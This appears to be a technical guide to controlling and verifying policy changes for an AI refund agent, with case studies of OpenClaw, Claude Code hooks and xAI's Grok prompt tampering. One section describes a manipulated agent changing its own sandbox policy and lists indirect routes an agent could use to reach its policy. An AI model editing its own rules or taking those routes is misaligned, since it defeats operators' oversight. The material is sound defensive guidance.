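| Authenticates the person | The database log shows only a shared account, so nobody knows whom to ask |
| Gets a colleague's review | Nobody asks whether she meant $1,000 or hit the zero once too often |
| Validates the whole policy | A faulty value sits in the table until some worker reads it |
| Assigns a new version number | Two different sets of rules are both called version 42 |
| Distributes the change | Workers get no message, and caches keep their old decisions |
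| Updates related settings | The system prompt still gives the old limit |
| Logs the change | Staff can't tell which refunds the new rule affected |

The lack of a new version number causes the most trouble because the shop's other safeguards rely on version numbers. Workers compare them to decide whether to load a policy, caches use them to separate old decisions from new ones, and the payment service uses them to reject outdated approvals. When the original policy and the edited one are both labeled version 42, none of these safeguards can distinguish them.

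The shop's workers load a policy only if it has a higher version number, so the $1,000 limit has no effect at first. A system that reads its policy at every decision would apply the limit immediately.

### Nine days later

Over the next nine days, the forty workers poll the table more than a million times. Each time, they read the number 42, see that it matches the number they already have, and stop. The engineer notices that a $700 refund still goes to staff for approval, decides that her edit didn't work, and forgets about it.

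On the ninth day, another team deploys an unrelated update to ten of the workers, which restarts them. A restarted worker has no policy in memory to compare with the table, so it loads whatever the row contains. Ten workers now allow refunds of up to $1,000 without approval, while the other thirty still have a limit of $100. If each request goes to a random worker, a quarter of requests are handled under a rule that nobody reviewed. A customer who submits a $700 claim three times has a 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% chance of getting it through without approval.

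The shop's monitoring shows nothing wrong. All forty workers report version 42, and the payment service accepts their approvals because its minimum is 42. If the workers share a cache whose keys include the policy version, the thirty unaffected workers can also reuse approvals from the other ten.

Staff will probably blame the deployment, since the trouble started with it. Rolling it back restarts the same ten workers, which read $1,000 from the row again. Restarting all forty, a common remedy when machines disagree, would give every worker the wrong limit. Correcting the row to $100 doesn't fix the ten workers, because the version number is still 42, so they don't reload it. Staff need to publish the $100 limit as version 43, which all forty will load. To find the refunds that wrongly went through, they have to search by worker and time, because the log records version 42 for every refund.

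An approved change can also spread a direct edit. Suppose that on day five, staff add a network address, and the control path builds version 43 by copying the current table, including the edited $1,000 limit. The reviewer sees only the new address and approves it, and every worker then loads the $1,000 limit under a proper version number. The control path should therefore keep each approved version in a separate store and build the next version from the latest approved one.

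### Preventing the write

The simplest defence is to let only the control path's database account write to the policy table and give engineers read access. This would have stopped the engineer, but a database administrator can usually restore their own write access. A script that changes the table's structure, or a tool that restores last week's backup after a disk failure, also needs broad permissions and may accidentally bring back an old limit.

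A trigger is code that the database runs automatically when a row changes. It can raise the version number and notify the workers, so that they load a direct edit soon after it is made. With such a trigger, all forty workers would have loaded the $1,000 limit within 32 seconds. This would have prevented the surprise on day nine, but it would also have put an unreviewed rule into force everywhere on day one. Staff would, however, have been able to see a version 43 with no matching approval.

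A better trigger rejects any update that doesn't include an approval number from the control path. An engineer could invent a number, so the trigger has to check it against a record she can't write to. Even then, a database administrator can disable the trigger, and some backup tools can switch triggers off while restoring data.

If a trigger assigns version numbers, the control path must not assign its own. Otherwise the trigger might number the engineer's edit 43 just before staff publish an approved version 43. Workers that had already loaded her edit would then ignore the approved version because it has the same number.

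### Detecting the write

Databases keep a log of committed changes to recover from crashes and update their replicas. In change-data capture, a separate program follows this log and passes on the changes. The shop can have this program check each change to the policy table for a matching approval and alert staff if there isn't one. This check would have caught the engineer's edit within seconds, even with the triggers switched off.

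The program learns about a change only after the database has committed it, so a worker may load a bad rule before the program learns of it. The log usually identifies a database account rather than a person. It can also have gaps. In MySQL, for example, a user with enough privileges can turn off this logging for their own session.

A hash of the policy's contents reveals an edit even when the version number stays the same. If each worker reports a hash along with its version, staff on day nine see thirty workers with one hash and ten with another. If the workers also compare hashes at every poll, they can detect the edit within 30 seconds instead of nine days later. A worker that finds a new hash with an unchanged version number should raise an alert and keep its current rules, because an approved version never changes.

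Before computing a hash, the software has to put the policy into a fixed format, or harmless differences such as "100" versus "100.00" will cause alerts. The shop must also keep the approved hash outside the policy table, because anyone who can edit both the limit and its hash can make them match.

### Signing the policy

A digital signature prevents that kind of matching edit. The control path signs each version with a private key that it keeps outside the database. The workers have the corresponding public key, which lets them check signatures but not create them. When the engineer changes 100 to 1000, the signature no longer matches the contents, and she can't make a new one.

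The signature has to cover the version number and the name of the system as well as the rules. If it covered only the rules, someone could take the signed rules from version 41, label them version 43 and restore the $500 limit. If it left out the system's name, a policy that staff signed for a test system, perhaps with a $10,000 limit, would also be valid in the real one.

Even a complete signature doesn't prevent a replay, in which somebody copies all of version 41 back into the table. The signature is genuine because staff did once approve those rules. Workers can reject the replay if they accept only version numbers that rise, but they have to remember the highest number through a restart:

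```
good = last accepted version, saved on the worker's own disk

at startup:
    load good, if there is one

at startup and at every poll:
    p = read the version, rules and signature from the database
    if the signature is invalid: alert and stop
    if p.version < good.version: alert and stop
    if p.version = good.version:
        if p.rules differ from good.rules: alert
        stop
    validate p, save it as good, and load it
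```

With this procedure, the ten restarted workers would have loaded the $100 limit from their own disks. The other workers would have checked the row at every poll, so the first alert would have come within 30 seconds of the edit.

A worker on a new machine has no saved version, so it might accept the replayed version 41. It can get the minimum version from the payment service and reject anything lower. Restoring a backup of the policy database doesn't change that minimum, because the payment service stores it separately.

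An attacker can also keep version 42 in place after staff publish version 43. The version number never falls, so the workers don't detect the attack. To prevent this, the control path can sign a short statement every minute giving the current version and the time, and the workers can treat an old statement as a failed poll. Refunds then depend on the control path running constantly, which is a heavy burden for a small shop. When the new version tightens the rules, raising the payment service's minimum version to 43 gives most of the same protection.

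When a row is rejected, staff can either stop refunds or keep the last good version, as with an invalid policy. If the workers keep the last good version, anyone who can write to the table can hold back an urgent new limit by typing one wrong character. The shop can accept that risk because raising the minimum at the payment service still stops payments under the old rules.

A signature shows that the control path produced a policy, but the policy may still be bad. Someone who gains control of the signing system, or persuades a careless reviewer, gets a valid signature for a $1,000 limit. The public key also needs protection, because if the workers read it from the policy database, an attacker can replace the key along with the rules.

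### Comparing three copies of the policy

None of these defences covers every route, so the shop should also run a job every minute that compares the approved, stored and running policies. The approved policy comes from the control path's separate store. For the running policy, each worker hashes the snapshot in its memory instead of passing on a hash from the database. Seeing which policies differ helps staff find the cause.

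| Approved | Stored | Running | Probable cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,000 | $100 everywhere | A direct edit that no worker has loaded | Correct the row before any worker restarts |
| $100 | $1,000 | $1,000 in ten workers | A direct edit, then a partial restart | Publish the $100 limit as version 43 |
| $100 | $100 | $1,000 in ten workers | Somebody corrected the row but not the workers | Publish the $100 limit as version 43 |
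| $100 | $500 | $100 everywhere | Somebody restored a backup containing version 41 | Store version 42 again and check what else the backup undid |

The job can miss an edit that somebody makes and reverses within a minute, but change-data capture would record it. A worker's hash also covers only the snapshot, so staff still have to test an actual refund to find out which limit the worker enforces.

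### Reverting drift automatically

A job that finds drift can either restore the approved policy, which is faster, or only alert staff. Suppose it only sends an alert. A direct edit raises the limit at 02:00, the workers load it, and nobody reads the alert until 08:00. At three fraudulent $400 claims a minute, the shop would lose $432,000 in those six hours.

But the edit may have been a good one. During a fraud, an engineer who can't reach the control path might set the limit to zero so that every refund needs approval. A job that restored the approved $100 limit would let small fraudulent claims through again, probably without the engineer noticing.

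The better choice is to permit only what both the approved policy and the edited one permit, until a person decides. For a refund limit this is just the smaller number:

- approved $100, edited to $1,000: enforce $100
- approved $100, edited to $0: enforce $0

If the software can't determine what both policies permit, as with a rewritten system prompt, it can disable the tools that the edit might affect and alert someone. Disabling tools may be too disruptive for a small change in wording, in which case an alert alone is reasonable.

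The job should save a copy of the edit before changing anything, so that staff can ask its author about it, and publish the repair under a new version number. If a forgotten deployment script writes 1000 into the row every few minutes, the job and the script could overwrite each other's changes all night. To prevent this, the job should stop after two or three repairs of the same row, keep the stricter limit in force and wait for a person to intervene.

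### Hand edits in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's main process, the Gateway, treats a hand edit to its settings file as untrusted until it has validated the file. The Gateway logs whether each accepted revision came from itself or from a file edit, so operators can find hand edits. An edit can take up to five minutes to reach the Gateway if the operating system doesn't report it.

Validation checks that the settings have the right form, but not that anyone approved them. An edit that widens a user's role will pass if the operator spells the role correctly. So the rule "untrusted until valid" protects mainly against mistakes, and the file's permissions have to keep out people who shouldn't change it.

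The Gateway doesn't apply an invalid hand edit but leaves it on disk, whereas it rejects an invalid change made through its own commands before saving it. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, a Gateway with an invalid file won't start unless its automatic migrations can repair the file. An operator might therefore make a typo on Monday, see everything working, and find on Friday that the Gateway won't come back after a reboot. This is a milder form of the shop's problem, because the restart causes an outage instead of loading a rule that nobody approved.

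OpenClaw saves a last-known-good copy of its configuration file after each successful startup, but the operator has to run a repair command to restore it. This is slower than an automatic restore, but it gives a person the chance to see what the rejected edit was for. The Gateway also refuses its own writes if they would shrink the file by more than half, unless the write explicitly allows it. If someone else makes a suspiciously large cut to the file, the Gateway keeps the last-known-good copy unchanged, even after a later small edit to the shortened file, so the operator can still recover the missing settings.

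If a hand edit overwrites a change that the Gateway has saved but not yet applied, the Gateway reports the conflict and lets people resolve it, rather than restoring its own change.

### What Claude Code's ConfigChange hook can block

Whether Claude Code's ConfigChange hook can keep an edit out of a running session depends on where the setting comes from, according to Anthropic.

| What changes | Does the hook run? | Can it block the change? |
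|---|---|---|
| The user's settings file | Yes | Yes |
| A project's shared or local settings file | Yes | Yes |
| A skill file, which contains instructions for a type of task | Yes | Yes |
| A managed settings file on the device | Yes | No |
| Managed preferences on macOS or policy in the Windows registry | No | No |
| Managed settings from Anthropic's servers | No | No |

Anthropic doesn't let hooks block changes to managed settings, so that an organization's policy always takes effect. Otherwise, a developer could install a hook that blocked the employer's new rules. The drawback is that a hook can log a direct edit to the managed settings file but can't stop it. Only file permissions can do that, so developers, and any agents running under their accounts, should not have write access to the file.

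When the hook blocks a change, Claude Code shows no message to the user or the model, even if the hook supplies a written reason. It records only a line in its debug log. A developer who adds a useful deny rule may believe it is in force when the hook has blocked it. The organization should have the hook notify the developer some other way.

Blocking also leaves the edit in the file. Anthropic says the block keeps new settings out of the running session, so the next session will presumably read the edit when it starts. To keep the edit out of later sessions, someone has to restore the file.

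Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* suggests logging each change to a file in the user's home folder. That log is enough to find accidental edits, but a program running under the user's account could rewrite it. Organizations that want evidence of deliberate tampering should send each record to another machine.

### Two failures in Grok's instructions

In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly refused to use sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025).

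A more serious case followed in May, when Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone had changed the prompt without authorization, bypassing the company's review process and instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say when the change ended. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the modification.

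xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It didn't explain how the employee had avoided the existing review, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the new checks would close that route.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that runs before the chatbot unexpectedly restored old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI staff noticed the replies on the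 morning of July 8, then ran experiments to find which lines caused them.

xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and would publish the new prompt. An anonymous web page, *groks instructies*, carries what appears to be the full statement. In that copy, xAI also says it retested Grok on the posts that had triggered the bad replies and added monitoring and checks before release.

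The two failures need different defences. The May change was a direct edit, and mandatory review or a signed prompt might have stopped it. xAI did not say that the July update skipped review. That update changed ordinary code and restored an old copy of instructions that nobody had deleted. Reviewing every edit to the stored prompt wouldn't necessarily catch this, because the extra lines came from somewhere else. Publishing the prompt wouldn't necessarily catch it either, because readers see the published text, not the text the model receives.

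In such a case, it is most useful to compare the approved prompt with the complete text that the software sends to the model. The software can compute a hash of that text just before sending it, after every component has added its part. The hash should leave out details that change between requests, often the date or the user's name. If xAI had compared the texts this way, it would have detected the restored instructions on the first request, without anyone having to notice an offensive reply.

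These accounts come from xAI, and outsiders can't easily verify whether the company kept its promises. In July, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked which of the checks promised in May the company had put in place.

### Agents that can change their own policy

Agents can make direct edits too. Two security advisories on OpenClaw, GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) and OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, report that a manipulated model could change settings reserved for the operator, including the sandbox policy. According to GitLab, OpenClaw had protected these settings with a hand-maintained list, which became incomplete as developers added new settings.

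An agent must not be able to write its own policy, however good its reasons seem. The policy exists for cases where the agent's judgment is wrong or somebody has manipulated the agent, and in those cases its reasons for changing a rule can't be trusted either. If an agent needs to edit some settings, designers should list the ones it may change and block everything else, so that any new setting stays blocked until somebody adds it to the list.

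Protecting the policy file or table isn't enough if the agent can reach the policy indirectly. The shop should check at least these routes:

- The database account that the agent's tools use may have write access to the policy table.
- The agent may be able to edit a script that the enforcement point runs, or the code that assembles the system prompt.
- The agent may be able to change the deployment files from which staff rebuild the workers.
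- A credential for the control path may sit in a file that the agent can read.

If the agent notices a new kind of fraud, it can still submit a lower limit to the control path for staff to approve. Letting the agent tighten rules without approval is less dangerous than letting it loosen them, but a manipulated agent could use this to block customers' refunds. The shop should therefore let it tighten only a few settings and make sure staff can reverse those changes quickly.

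### Making a direct edit in an emergency

Suppose the control path is down while fraudulent $90 claims are getting through under the $100 limit. Staff should first try to stop them without editing the policy, such as by switching off the refund tool. If that isn't enough, they can edit the row directly under an agreed procedure.

1. A named person on the emergency rota requests write access. The system grants it under that person's own name, cancels it after 30 minutes and tells the rest of the team.
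2. The person writes down the exact edit, the current values and the reason. A second person reads it before it runs. If nobody else is available, one person may tighten a rule alone, but a colleague has to review the edit within the hour. Loosening a rule always requires two people.
3. They run the edit as a single transaction that checks the old values and raises the version number.

```
begin transaction
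    update refund_policy
       set refund_limit = 0, version = 43
     where refund_limit = 100 and version = 42
    if this did not change exactly one row: roll back
    record who made the edit, when and why
commit
```

4. They check that all forty workers report version 43 with the same hash. Because the edit tightens the limit, they also raise the payment service's minimum to 43.
5. They mark version 43 as an emergency edit, so that the job that looks for drift reminds staff about it instead of reverting it.
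6. When the control path is working again, staff enter the rules they want to keep as version 44, with the usual review and validation. The control path has to read the highest stored number first, or it may issue a second version 43.

If a colleague has changed the row in the meantime, the edit does nothing, and the person has to look again before deciding.

An edit that loosens the rules should expire after a set time, such as four hours. Staff can have the system prepare the stricter rules in advance as the next version. An edit that tightens the rules should stay in effect, with reminders, until somebody reviews it, like the organization's other emergency changes.

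Signed policies complicate this procedure because the workers will reject a row typed by hand. The shop can create a second signing key for emergencies, keep it away from the control path, and program the workers to accept its signature only on a version that permits nothing new. For the refund limit, a worker checks that the new number is no higher than the old one. Someone who stole this key could stop customers from getting automatic refunds but couldn't raise the limit.

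## Testing that the new rules are in force

Five minutes after version 42 goes into the database, a manager asks whether the $100 refund limit is in force. An engineer who sees 100 in the table knows only that somebody saved the number. If she says yes, she could be making any of four claims: that the control path saved the change, that it distributed the change to the workers, that the workers loaded it, or that they enforce it on real refunds.

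| Claim | Evidence in the shop | Why the next claim may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | The table contains version 42, and its hash matches the approved one | A worker may have lost its connection to the database |
| Distributed | Each worker's log records that it fetched version 42 | The worker may have rejected the rules as invalid |
| Loaded | Each worker reports version 42 and a hash of the rules in its memory | A component may have a private copy of the limit, or a cache may return an old decision |
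| Enforced | A $300 test refund goes to staff, and an $80 one goes through | |

Even the last claim holds only for the route tested. If the agent can also issue refunds through a second tool, that tool needs its own test.

### Evidence from three products

OpenShell's wait option, described earlier, gives evidence that a policy has loaded. According to NVIDIA, the command exits with code 0 if the policy loaded, 1 if validation failed and 124 if it timed out. After a timeout, a script should check the revision's status with the "policy list" command.

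A loaded revision may permit more than its author expects, because OpenShell adds its own entries for service providers attached to the sandbox. An operator who removes an address should print the full policy, which includes those entries, to check that none of them still permits the address.

A blocked test connection can also mislead the operator, because a sandbox in quarantine blocks every new connection. The operator should read the reason for the denial, which includes the validation failure during quarantine, and try a connection that the new policy permits.

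OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* explains that "config.set" confirms only that the Gateway saved a change, while "config.patch" and "config.apply" save the change and wait until the running Gateway has applied it. If the Gateway saves the change but can't apply it, the command returns an error, which may include a hash of the saved configuration as a receipt.

After that error, sending the same patch again may not put the new rule into force, because the saved file already contains the change and the Gateway may report that there is nothing to do. The operator has to follow the error's instructions, which call for either "config.apply" or a restart. Afterward, the applied hash should match the saved one. Revision numbers are less useful for this check because OpenClaw counts them separately in each running Gateway, so they can't show that two Gateways have the same rules.

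If ZeroClaw, another gateway for agents, saves a change but can't load it, it instead restores the old file and returns an error, according to ZeroClaw Labs. The saved and running rules then match, but if the change tightened a rule, neither has the tighter version, and a restart won't bring it back.

In Claude Code, the "/status" command names the source of the organization's settings, such as "remote" for Anthropic's servers. If the line is missing, the program has found no managed policy. If it names a different source from the one the administrator used, a higher-ranked source has displaced the new settings. A second command, "claude doctor", lists invalid entries that the program dropped. Anthropic says it also reports one of four outcomes for the download from its servers:

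- The settings loaded.
- The organization has none.
- The download failed, in which case the command gives the cause and whether a stored copy applies.
- Claude Code skipped the download, in which case the command gives the reason.

The status line identifies the source but not the version, so a session that last polled 50 minutes ago can show the same line as one that already has the new rule. An administrator can look for the rule with "/permissions", which lists the permission rules in effect. For changes that don't appear in that list, the administrator could add a harmless marker to each version, such as a rule denying a made-up command called "policy-42".

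To test enforcement, the administrator can ask Claude to run a harmless command that the new rule forbids. The test passes only if the model requests the command and the permission system blocks it. A refusal from the model doesn't show that the rule is in force, because the model may have declined without trying the command.

### One test for each worker

The shop's requests go to workers at random. If staff send 50 test refunds through the ordinary entrance, the expected number of workers that receive none is:

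40 × (39/40)⁵⁰ ≈ 11.3

Fifty correct answers therefore leave about 11 workers untested. The average number of test refunds needed to reach all forty is:

40 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/40) ≈ 171

Much of this effort goes into reaching the last few workers. When only one has yet to be reached, each request has a 1 in 40 chance of reaching it, so it takes another 40 requests on average. Staff would need about 264 requests in total for a 95% chance of reaching all 40 workers.

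Random tests are still good at finding a widespread fault. If ten workers have the wrong limit, as after the partial restart described earlier, ten test refunds have a 94% chance of reaching at least one of them. But if a single worker is stuck on version 41, 50 test refunds have a 28% chance of missing it. The chance of missing it is higher if the software keeps each customer's session on one worker, because every test from the same session then reaches the same worker.

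Staff should instead send a request for one test refund to each of the forty workers by name. They should get the names from the system that deploys the workers, not from the workers' own reports, because a worker that has lost its connection may not report. Each reply should include the name of the worker that made the decision. Requests sent directly to a worker skip anything that happens at the ordinary entrance, so staff should also send a few requests through that entrance.

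Each worker needs at least two test refunds, one for $300 that it should block and one for $80 that it should allow. Without the second test, a worker that blocks everything would pass. To test the caches, staff should also submit a $300 refund before the change and repeat the identical request afterward, because a refund with a new order number can't match a cached decision.

Staff can run these tests on the live system if the payment service recognizes test orders and moves no money for them. The workers must not be able to tell test orders from real ones. If a worker's code handled the two differently, the tests would not show how it handles real refunds.

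### The decision log

Tests show what the workers do with invented refunds. To find out what happened to real ones, staff need a log with an entry for every decision, including refusals. The entry for the $300 refund that was in flight at 14:00:00 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of decision | 13:59:50 |
| Action | Refund of $300 on order 20817 |
| Policy version | 41 |
| Policy hash | 9c1e… |
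| Decision | Allow |
| Enforcement point | Worker 17 |
| Approval | None |
| Time of effect | 14:00:10 |

The version and hash must come from the snapshot that the worker used for the decision. A cached decision should keep the version that the worker used when first making it.

The worker can't fill in the last field because it has no information about when the money will move. The payment service should record that time under the same refund number so the log can join the two records. The approval field should identify who approved the action and which request they saw.

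This query finds the refunds that the shop paid after 14:00:00 under version 41 and that version 42 would have sent to staff:

```
select refund_id, amount, worker, decided_at, paid_at
  from decision_log
 where policy_version = 41
   and paid_at > 14:00:00 on the day of the change
   and amount > 100
   and approval is empty
 order by paid_at
```

Without the last two conditions, the query would also return refunds that both versions permit.

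The query should return about 74 refunds, plus any from cached decisions, if the shop has neither a second check nor a minimum version at the payment service. This total comes from the earlier estimates of 40 refunds already awaiting payment at 14:00:00 and 34 that workers approved afterward under the old limit. The last payment should come no later than 14:01:52, the 112-second bound calculated earlier. A payment at 14:05 would mean that some worker or cache still has the old limit, and its entry identifies the worker.

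If staff raised the payment service's minimum to 42 at 14:00:00, the query should return almost nothing. An empty result can also mean that the log has stopped recording, so staff should check that the log has entries for version 42 from the same period.

The query can also miss some refunds if the system clocks disagree. For example, if the payment service's clock is three seconds behind the database's, a refund paid at 14:00:02 appears in the log at 13:59:59, and the query misses it. Staff can start the search a few seconds early and check the extra entries by hand.

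Staff can also search by hash. After a direct edit like the one that raised the limit to $1,000, they can list the entries for version 42 whose hash differs from the approved one.

### Seven tests for the refund system

The tests below assume that the shop has adopted the safeguards described earlier, including signed policies, a minimum version at the payment service and a copy of the last good policy on each worker's disk. All but the first belong in a separate copy of the system, because they involve deliberate damage. Tests 1 to 3 start with version 41 in force, and the others start with version 42.

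| Test | What staff do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal change | Publish version 42 and send test refunds to each worker by name | Within 32 seconds, all forty report version 42 with the approved hash, send a $300 refund to staff and pay an $80 one |
| 2. Change during payment | Pause a $300 refund after its check, store version 42, raise the payment service's minimum to 42 and release the refund | The payment service refuses it, the worker checks it again and sends it to staff, and the customer gets no message that the shop has paid |
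| 3. Invalid policy | Submit a version 42 with the limit "1OO", then put it in the table without going through the control path | The control path rejects it. Workers that read it from the table switch off the refund tool, keep version 41 for everything else and alert staff |
| 4. Direct database edit | Change the limit to 1000, leave the version at 42 and restart ten workers | An alert arrives within 30 seconds, and all forty workers still send a $700 refund to staff |
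| 5. Replay of an old version | Copy version 41 and its genuine signature back into the table, then start a worker on a new machine | The running workers raise an alert within 30 seconds and keep version 42, and the new worker refuses version 41 and pays nothing |
| 6. Start with the policy server unreachable | Disconnect one worker from the policy database, wait two minutes and restart it | It pays nothing until it has reconnected and read the current version |
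| 7. Rollback | Publish the rules of version 41 as version 43, then deliver a late copy of version 42 | All forty workers report version 43 and keep it, a $300 refund goes through without approval, and the log records it under 43 |

A test can pass for the wrong reason. In test 3, staff have to sign the faulty policy with a key that the test system accepts. Otherwise the workers will reject the policy because of its signature and never run the code that handles invalid rules. In test 4, a worker that had stopped paying refunds altogether would also send a $700 refund to staff, so staff should check that an $80 refund goes through at the same time.

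Test 2 needs a pause built into the test system. Staff could time the test by hand to fall within the shop's 20-second gap, but not within the 50-millisecond gap that remains after a second check.

The right result in test 6 depends on what the organization has chosen. The shop's test waits two minutes to let the worker's 90-second limit pass. An organization that has configured Claude Code to require fresh settings should check that the program exits and that the login command still works.

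Staff should see each test fail before relying on it. For test 1, they can keep one worker at version 41 and check that the test flags that worker. They should run test 1 after every policy change and the other six after every software update, because an update can remove a safeguard without changing the policy.

### What official rules require

U.S. federal agencies choose their security requirements, called controls, from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Three of these controls apply directly to policy changes. NIST's latest release of the catalog, in August 2025, did not change them.

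CM-3, on change control, requires an organization to decide which types of change it will control, review each proposed change considering its effects on security and privacy, and document the decision. The organization must also keep records of the changes for a period it chooses. NIST's discussion of the control includes unscheduled and unauthorized changes, so an emergency edit to the refund table also needs a record.

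CM-5 requires organizations to restrict who can make changes. They can also add enhancements to this basic control. One requires two qualified people to approve and carry out certain changes, and another requires the system to automatically record how it enforces the restrictions.

CM-6 requires settings to reflect "the most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements" and requires the organization to document and approve any deviation. NIST lists three possible responses to an unauthorized change: alerting staff, restoring the approved setting and, in extreme cases, halting the affected processing.

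An organization could satisfy much of CM-3 by documenting a rule change well, even if no worker had loaded the new rule. An enhancement to a fourth control, CM-4, comes closest to requiring a check that the rule is enforced. It requires the organization to verify after a change that the affected controls work as intended and produce the desired result. Test 1 does this for the refund limit.

Some controls apply only to certain systems. The U.S. Department of Education's *Configuration Management Standards* (2025) applies CM-5 to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but its main list for CM-3 includes only moderate- and high-impact systems.

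Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. These include systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The shop's refund agent probably falls outside both groups, but a similar agent that made loan decisions might not.

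Policy versions matter under the Act, though Article 12 doesn't mention them, because a new rule outside the model could count as a substantial modification. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the Act's definition of that term as a change made after release that the original conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The developer of a loan agent could reduce uncertainty about which changes qualify by describing in the assessment which limits operators may change and how far. A log with a version and hash in every entry would then show when the system had operated outside that range.

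How much the log must record about the people involved is less clear. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or check something. The text of Article 12 only partly supports this. It explicitly requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. But if a loan agent's log recorded only "approved", an investigator couldn't tell whether the approver had seen the final amount or an earlier one.
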